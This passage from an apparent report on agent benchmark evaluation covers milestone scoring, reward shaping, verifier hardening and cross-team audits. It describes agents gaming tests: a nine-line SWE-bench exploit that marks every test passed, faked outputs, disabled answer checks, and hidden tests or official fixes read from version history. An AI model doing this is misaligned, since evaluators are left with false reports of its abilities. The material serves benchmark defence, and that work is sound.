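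Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state a value, called its potential and written Φ. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the credit is the change in potential.

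In the sales task, an empty working folder might have a potential of 0, a folder with the four figures 0.5, a folder with the total as well 0.75, and a finished task 1. Saving the figures earns 0.5 and deleting them costs 0.5. For any loop, such as from state A to B to C and back to A, the terms cancel:

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

On any other path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). So without discounting, an evaluator gets the same total by scoring only the final state and subtracting the starting state's score. The subtraction also removes the points a null agent would get for changing nothing.

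With discounting, the credits over a run that never ends add up to −Φ(start), provided the potential stays within fixed limits. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so the extra credit can't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make worse behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures to credit that did not follow the rule, and show how to build a potential from sub-goals.

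The rule doesn't test whether the agent did the work to reach its current state. If the verifier accepts four invented figures, the potential rises by 0.5, as it would for real ones. If faking the final email is the easiest way to pass the final check, it remains the best strategy, because the rule doesn't change how strategies rank. The rule can also briefly penalise honest corrections, since an agent that deletes wrong figures the verifier had accepted loses 0.5 until it saves the right ones.

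### Try the milestones out first

Before using a set of milestones, an evaluator can run a few scripted attempts whose correct scores are obvious. For the sales task, judged only on what the instruction asks:

| Scripted attempt | Correct score | What a different score means |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | The starting state already earns credit |
| Saves four invented figures without opening a file | 0 | The verifier counts figures without checking them |
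| Follows the reference solution | 1 | The checks or the solution contain a mistake |
| Emails the right total without saving any working | 1 | The milestones demand one particular method |

Scoring a do-nothing attempt takes very little effort and finds real faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in a 30-item checklist for benchmark designers, and treats any points given for an empty response as a fault in the task's scoring logic. The test would have caught the 4.9% that two broken agents earned on MacAgentBench.

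An agent that lists many possible answers is also worth running, because it can expose weak checks that a null agent, which says nothing, would not reveal. Some checks in WebArena, a set of web tasks, search for the right answer anywhere in the agent's reply. According to Wang and colleagues, a fixed reply that lists the numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no", "true" and "false" passes many of them.

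The reference solution should get full marks. In DMAIC-Bench, it scores 1.000 on every task, and a null agent scores 0.000. Peng and colleagues point out that these results show only that the scorer and the reference solutions agree. If the designers misunderstood a rule and built the mistake into both, the reference solutions would still get full marks, so Peng and colleagues also asked human experts to confirm the correct decisions.

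It is hardest to test whether other valid solutions pass, because the designer may not have thought of them. For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently complete each task. Several advanced agents then attempt it, and the developers read the runs for valid methods that the designer missed. The developers loosen the check if the acceptable results vary only in limited ways. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task.

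### Attack the verifier

Scripted attempts find only the faults that someone thought of. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search for other faults. It reads a benchmark's code, lists possible weaknesses, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to an agent during the test.

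One agent achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and it found 219 distinct flaws across the ten. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code were enough. The agent adds a file that the testing software loads automatically, and the file changes every test result to "passed".

These results show which exploits the benchmarks allow, but not what agents usually do. BenchJack had time to study the code solely to break it, and as Luo and colleagues note, only the records of real runs show which flaws agents have used. Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. If all the milestones of a task share a verifier, one flaw that affects every task can let an agent pass them all.

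The flaws were harder to fix than to find. After one round of repairs, the original attacks almost always failed. But when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Those four then went through three rounds of repair and attack, which brought the share below 10% on all of them and to zero on WebArena and the original OSWorld.

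Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. Some benchmarks run the agent and the verifier in the same environment, or even the same process, and patches can't undo that. It is better to copy the agent's results to a separate machine and score them there. With milestones, the results must be copied at each checkpoint, which is more work than copying them once at the end.

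### How much repair can achieve

Zhong and colleagues first measured how many tasks agents could exploit. They told three advanced models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and didn't show the models the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

That figure depends on the counting method. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reports the same number of successful attacks, 3,632, but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks as exploitable, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it counts 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13 in the earlier paper. Because the attack totals match, the difference probably comes from how the same runs were assigned to tasks.

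Zhong and colleagues repaired the tasks using a loop of three model roles. A hacker tries to pass without doing the work, a fixer changes the verifier to block the attack, and a solver attempts the task as intended to check that it is still possible. The loop repeats until the hacker has no new attacks to try or has used up its attempts.

The researchers got their best result on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. One known trick replaces the timer so that every program appears to take no time. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out 133 attacks based on 15 published exploits, and the success rate fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, although the rate for attacks without such hints fell from 39% to 17%.

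The KernelBench tasks share a single verifier, so a fix found on one task protects all of them. The repaired verifier for the task used in the evaluation contained fixes from 13 other tasks. But Terminal-Bench tasks each need their own checks. Most milestones are more like the Terminal-Bench tasks, because "found the right file" and "computed the right total" need different pass conditions.

The later paper scores the agent's work in a separate environment before starting the loop. It uses a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the repairs on Terminal-Bench, and stronger models to test them. These are the results, in percent of attempts, for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

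| Attempts that pass | Original | With separate scoring | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attacks by an agent that can read the verifier | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Separate scoring alone blocks most of the published exploits, because many of them tamper with the verifier. It hardly helps against an agent that can read the verifier's code. Even after the full loop, such an agent's exploits succeed 63% of the time. This matters for public benchmarks, because an agent with internet access can read their code.

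Repeated attacks also found faults that a single round missed. In one task, where the agent had to fix a function in an astronomy program, the hacker disabled the routine that compared its answers with the correct ones. When the fixer wrote a new routine, the hacker overwrote that too, and it later made up answers for the test cases and ended the tests early. The fixer repaired the task after each new attack. Three attacks by Opus 5 all failed against the final version, while three out of three succeeded against a version repaired only once.

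### Block the information, not just the route

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks in which agents had found, or could find, protected information. In one, the agent had copied the official fix for a software bug from the version history. The repair had to remove the fix from the environment the agent worked in, because changing the instructions or the grading would have left it there. Deleting the mention of the fix in the task's settings would not have helped either, because the testing software never used that field.

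In another, three models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts, but all three downloaded an existing one. They had found it in different places, so the researchers cut off internet access instead of blocking each address. Each model then got three new attempts. Claude Fable 5 passed once, by measuring the parts itself, and the other eight attempts failed. These results show that the task can be done without the shortcut, but that the earlier scores measured very little of this skill.

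The remaining case shows why repeating the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair. The researchers blocked a command that retrieved protected content from the version history. When they replayed the recorded run, the command failed, so the repair seemed to work. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted the copy, they ran new attempts, in which the agent passed once legitimately and never accessed the hidden test.

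Luo and colleagues therefore recommend replaying the exploit first and then running new agents, with the same reviewers judging any passes. A few new attempts can still miss a leak. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. The evidence comes from only three tasks on two benchmarks. When an evaluator tests milestones separately, every prepared state needs the same checks.

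### What tighter checks cost

The fixer's easiest way to stop an attack is often to forbid something that honest solutions also need. This happened on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved time by using the reference solution instead of a model as the solver. The fixer blocked a standard programming function shown in the task's instructions, but the reference solution still passed because it never uses that function.

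| KernelBench verifier | Attacks that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% |
| Repaired by the loop | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired, then relaxed | 0% | 98% |

The repaired verifier at first stopped every attack by rejecting all solutions, including honest ones. The researchers then showed the fixer some honest solutions that had failed and asked it to relax the checks. The published 0% attack success rate comes with usable scores for honest solutions only because of this second step.

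On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model acted as the solver throughout. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking a success message, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula.

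The later team's repairs rejected far fewer honest solutions because the team tested each repair in three ways. A model reviewed the change, the verifier had to accept a collection of earlier honest solutions, and a new agent had to solve the task without help. One repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a valid new one that needed an extra file, and only the new agent's attempt revealed this. With all three tests, 91.2% of honest attempts by Opus 5 passed. Without them, 71.2% passed, while the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier fell only from 63.1% to 57.5%.

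These losses compound when evaluators multiply pass rates across milestones. Zhong and colleagues' repairs on Terminal-Bench reduced honest passes by about 14%. The same loss at each of four milestones would reduce the product to 0.86⁴, or about 55%, of its correct value. The smaller losses in the later study would leave it at about 92%. Evaluators forecasting a dangerous ability may therefore do better to use a slightly looser check and have people read the passing runs than to use a strict check that rejects one in seven sound results.

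## How can different evaluators check one another's milestones?

Evaluators check one another's tasks, settings and labels, but rarely their choice of milestones. In a fuller check, two teams would separately divide the same task into milestones and compare the resulting scores.

### What evaluators check now

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two properties of a test. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. *Outcome validity* means that the verifier passes a run if and only if the run succeeded.

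Task validity and outcome validity also apply to single milestones. If the sales agent copies 160,000 from an old email, the verifier correctly finds the total in the working file, but the agent didn't have to add anything up. The fault is in task validity, and the evaluator should remove the email or change the figures. If the verifier accepts four invented figures, the fault is in outcome validity, and the evaluator should fix the check.

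Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. One way to attack a database is to tell it to pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and then time its replies. The benchmark passed any agent whose pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran the command, which raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Blocking that shortcut lowered success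 rates by 10 percentage points. The headline 33% reduction in overestimated performance is also in percentage points, and the faulty pause check seems to account for almost all of it.

The checklist can help an auditor find milestones that don't measure what their designer intended, but it helps less in deciding whether another designer would have chosen those milestones.

Evaluators can also compare their test conditions, if they publish enough detail. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this only by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule. The difference probably mattered little, since only two of CAISI's 2,490 attempts succeeded by looking up newer code, but nobody could have known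 that from the scores alone.

Public transcripts also help when someone finds a loophole later. SWE-bench's developers host the logs behind its leaderboard, so other people could check how much agents' access to the version history had affected past results.

Pass rates can hide even basic faults. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks and found that one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. Anyone who saw only its pass rate might have concluded that it lacked the skill.

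### The joint exercise and the official guidance

In 2025, government institutes tested agents together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the results. The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored.

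One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people and two judge models marked the runs. The models' marks differed from the people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge model and the language.

Some of these disagreements were about where a step begins. In several runs, the agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask for clarification. Human annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The annotators also disagreed with one another about the same run. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on pass conditions for ambiguous tasks.

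The other part covered hacking. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two models on two benchmarks with the same settings: ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text), and the same tools. Each then changed one setting at a time:

| What they varied | Effect on success rates |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest of all |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | Higher values hurt one model but not the other |
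| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the token limit | Almost none |

Starting from a shared baseline is a good way to find out why two evaluators get different scores, because it rules out most other explanations. The institutes did not vary the milestones, but the large effect of the benchmark suggests that what an evaluator asks an agent to do can matter more than the settings, although the two benchmarks differed mainly in difficulty.

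Official guidance says little about milestones either. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance that CAISI released for comment in January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want CAISI to go further and call transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety.

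The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, and it leaves the evaluation of agents to other documents, though many of its practices also apply to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

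Using the same criteria is right for comparing models. But if every evaluator adopts the same milestones, they will all make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like evidence that their results are correct.

### A protocol for checking milestones

The protocol in this table combines these practices with results from the experiments on milestone scores. It is not an established standard, and no published evaluation appears to have followed all of it.

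| Step | How far evaluators have tried it |
|---|---|
| 1. State what each milestone is evidence for | Guidance asks for this for whole evaluations |
| 2. Have two teams decompose the task independently | Apparently untried for agent tasks |
| 3. Score the same stored runs under both decompositions and publish the range | Tried with different weights, and with several lists of criteria by one model, but not with two teams' milestones |
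| 4. Have two people label a sample | Tried often |
| 5. Compare product estimates with whole-task runs | Tried on ten short tasks |
| 6. Compare prepared states with states that agents reach themselves | Tried on one short task |
| 7. Freeze the definitions before testing | Widely advised, sometimes done |
| 8. Repeat the audit for each new model generation | Tried for shortcuts, but not for the choice of milestones |

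A statement of what the "compute" milestone is evidence of might read, "The agent can add four figures it has found. A total copied from elsewhere doesn't count." For a forecast of harm, the same milestone might mean only that the agent can obtain the total by any route that works outside the test. Both teams need the same statement of purpose. Otherwise their scores may differ as they did on the sales task, where two designs gave the same run 0.25 and 1.0, mostly because their designers wanted to know different things.

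Two teams each break the task into milestones. Each team gets the instruction, the statement of purpose and access to the task, but not the other team's list. RubricBench merged its lists before scoring, but the teams shouldn't do so here, because merging would remove the disagreement that this step is meant to measure.

To score old runs under new milestones, an evaluator needs a record of the intermediate states as well as the final one. If an agent saves the four figures and later deletes the file, the second team can't check that milestone without a copy of the folder from before the deletion. The agents also must not have seen either team's milestones. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, agents submitted an answer at each milestone, so the milestones influenced what the agents did. Rescoring those runs under another decomposition would bias the comparison against the new one.

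Evaluators should publish the range of the differences between agents as well as the range of each agent's scores. Under the three designs for the ten-step example, agent B's scores range from 0.40 to 0.70 and agent C's from 0.50 to 0.75. C is ahead under every design, but a reader who saw only these overlapping ranges would probably call the comparison undecided.

Two people should label the sample without seeing each other's labels or a model's. In the joint exercise, the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet so that they wouldn't influence the annotators. The sample should contain plenty of both passes and failures, because Cohen's kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every label is the same. It should also be large enough to rule out a high error rate. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still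 be nearly 5%.

Models can help review large numbers of transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models check each transcript against a list of known problems, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. While developing the system, CAISI used cases where the reviewers disagreed to find unclear rules. Milestone teams could do the same, but they should publish the level of agreement from before they clarified the rules, because the later figure will be inflated.

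Multiplying the success rates of milestones often gives too low an estimate of the success rate for the whole task, so evaluators should compare the estimate with the measured rate wherever agents succeed often enough. Measuring a success rate with a typical error of one fifth of its value takes about 25 runs if the rate is 50%, 225 if it is 10%, and 2,475 if it is 1%. If an agent almost never completes a task, evaluators can make the comparison with a stronger agent or an easier version of the task.

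If multiplying one team's milestone pass rates together gives the agent's measured success rate, and doing the same with the other team's gives a figure that is far too low, the second team has probably listed a milestone that successful runs can skip. But evaluators can't safely use the size of that error to correct the estimate for a weaker agent, because the two agents may take different routes.

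**Prepared states.** The evaluator runs each sub-task from the prepared state and from states sampled from the agent's own passing runs, then compares the pass rates. Small differences matter because they compound over many milestones, but detecting them takes many runs. If agents pass a milestone 99% of the time from their own states but only 95% from a prepared state, an evaluator needs about 144 runs from each kind of start for that gap to be twice its standard error. Spreading these runs over eight milestones, with 18 from each kind of start per milestone, would be enough to detect a gap that all eight share, but not to find one bad state.

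Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators should settle the threshold for a dangerous ability while designing the test, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. Milestones should be settled during design for the same reason. METR warned in an early example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy that AI developers might face intense pressure to rebuild an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold, and could design the new version to give the result they want.

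If a test reveals a legitimate route that neither team foresaw, they can still correct the frozen milestone, rescore all the stored runs, and publish both sets of scores.

Evaluators need to repeat the audit for each new generation of models because new models find new routes and shortcuts. Tasks can also break as their environment changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, so one agent's score in that section was 28 points too low. If evaluators store runs from older models, they can rescore them under the revised milestones even after developers withdraw the models.

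### How much each extra check adds

Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between more raters and more decompositions. They can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, to make that choice. It splits the variance of scores by source, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is a typical generalizability study. It separates the variance among 30 writers from the variance due to writing tasks and to raters. A study of milestones would use agents in place of writers and decompositions in place of writing tasks.

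Suppose a study finds these variances in partial-credit scores. The figures are invented for illustration:

- *Between agents: 0.04.* This is the real difference that the evaluator wants to measure. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2.
- *Agent by decomposition: 0.01.* Some decompositions favour some agents, as when a milestone after step 5 helps agent A.
- *Labelling error: 0.01.* Raters sometimes mark the same milestone differently.

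A decomposition that raises every agent's score equally doesn't appear in the list, because it can't change a ranking. With d decompositions and r raters for each, the reliability of the comparison is

reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01/d + 0.01/(d × r))

Reliability is the real variance divided by the sum of the real variance and the error variance that remains after averaging. It is roughly the correlation we would expect between the agents' scores in this evaluation and their scores in a repeat with new decompositions and raters.

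| Decompositions | Raters for each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 |

Using one rater on each of three decompositions is clearly more reliable than using three raters on one decomposition, though both produce the same number of labels. Extra raters reduce only the labelling error, while extra decompositions also reduce the error that comes from the choice of milestones. On these figures, adding a second team with one rater improves reliability as much as adding an unlimited number of raters to the first team's milestones.

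If two agents' true scores differ by 0.1 and the errors are roughly normal, one decomposition and one rater would put the agents in the wrong order 31% of the time. Adding two raters would reduce this to 27%, while adding two decompositions instead would reduce it to 19%.

These results depend on the invented variances, and extra decompositions may help even more with real ones. When Claude wrote three lists of criteria for the same coding tasks, the variance between lists was about 16 times the variance between repeated scores under one list. But some of the variance between lists may have come from shifts that changed every proposed solution's score equally, which wouldn't affect a comparison between solutions.

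Those equal shifts also count as error in absolute scores. If their variance is 0.02, reliability is only 0.50 with one decomposition and one rater, and 0.75 with three decompositions and one rater for each. Evaluators therefore need more decompositions to say that an agent is "60% of the way there" than to rank agents.

Researchers already apply this theory to AI benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of agents would survive new tasks, new benchmarks or new software around the model. It makes the same point that adding tasks won't always fix a leaderboard when agents' advantages depend on the test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar limit for benchmarks graded by models, where part of the error remains however many test items evaluators add. NIST has used related statistical models to break down the variance in 22 language models' scores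 on three benchmarks. None of these studies treats the choice of milestones as a source of variance.

To apply the theory, evaluators first need a pilot study. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs of each combination and points out that a single run of each can't separate an interaction from random noise. A milestone study likewise needs at least two sets of labels under each decomposition to separate agent-by-decomposition variance from labelling error.

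Checking milestones this way also requires many agents. With two teams, one rater each and only five agents, a measured error variance of 0.02 would be compatible with a true value from 0.007 to 0.17. With twenty agents, the range narrows to between 0.012 and 0.043. A small pilot can therefore show that the choice of milestones affects scores, but it can't estimate reliability to two decimal places.

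### Is it worth the cost?

The second team can apply its decomposition to runs that already exist. At AISI's figure of about $85 for a long run, reusing 200 stored runs saves about $17,000.

Whole-task runs account for most of the cost. At the same price per run, measuring a success rate to within a fifth of its value would cost about $2,100 if the rate is 50%, $19,000 if it is 10%, and $210,000 if it is 1%. Labelling also takes a lot of time. If labelling a run takes two hours, having two people each label the same 60 runs takes 240 hours in total.

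Few evaluators could do all this for every task. According to UK AISI, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change a decision, and to start with light testing. For milestones, evaluators might use two decompositions with one rater each for most tasks, and apply the full protocol only where a release decision depends on the score.

### When both teams miss the same thing

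Two teams can agree on milestones because they are right or because they have made the same mistake. If each has a 30% chance of overlooking a legitimate way to complete the task, and their oversights are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If both build their milestones from the same reference solution, which doesn't include that method, the chance that both miss it could be close to 30%.

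Generalizability theory can't detect errors that milestone lists share, because it assumes that the lists are a fair sample of all the reasonable ones. Two lists copied from one walk-through will give similar scores, so the calculated reliability will be high even if both lists are wrong in the same way. Teams that use the same language model to draft their milestones have the same problem.

One remedy is to give the reference solution to only one team and have the other work from the instruction and the environment, or from a different successful run. Their scores will probably differ more and the calculated reliability will probably fall, but the lower figure will be more accurate.

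Evaluators also need checks that don't depend on either team's milestone list. Whole-task runs are the best, because an agent that finishes by an unlisted route still counts as a success, provided the final verifier is sound. Running null agents, which do nothing, and deliberately attacking the scoring can expose unearned credit that both teams overlooked.

### Secret tasks

Evaluators often have good reasons to keep tasks secret, because developers may train on published tasks and some tasks contain dangerous information. Publishing milestones adds to these risks, since an ordered list of intermediate results is close to a solution.

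ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. When evaluators can't release a dataset, the post suggests that they explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps provide synthetic examples. Under this approach, the second team could come from another trusted institute. The public would see the range of scores and the agreement between raters, but not the milestones.

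Evaluators can keep their milestones secret and still show that they fixed them before testing. To do this, they publish a cryptographic hash of the file that defines the milestones before they start testing. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Anyone who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

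NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This guards against developers training models on the test data, but outsiders still have to trust whoever wrote the test. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but they list what to share as an open question.

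CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, which lets outsiders inspect the work while the other tasks stay secret. But an evaluator who picks the subset can leave out the tasks with the most doubtful milestones. Drawing the subset at random, or letting the outsiders choose it, would be safer.
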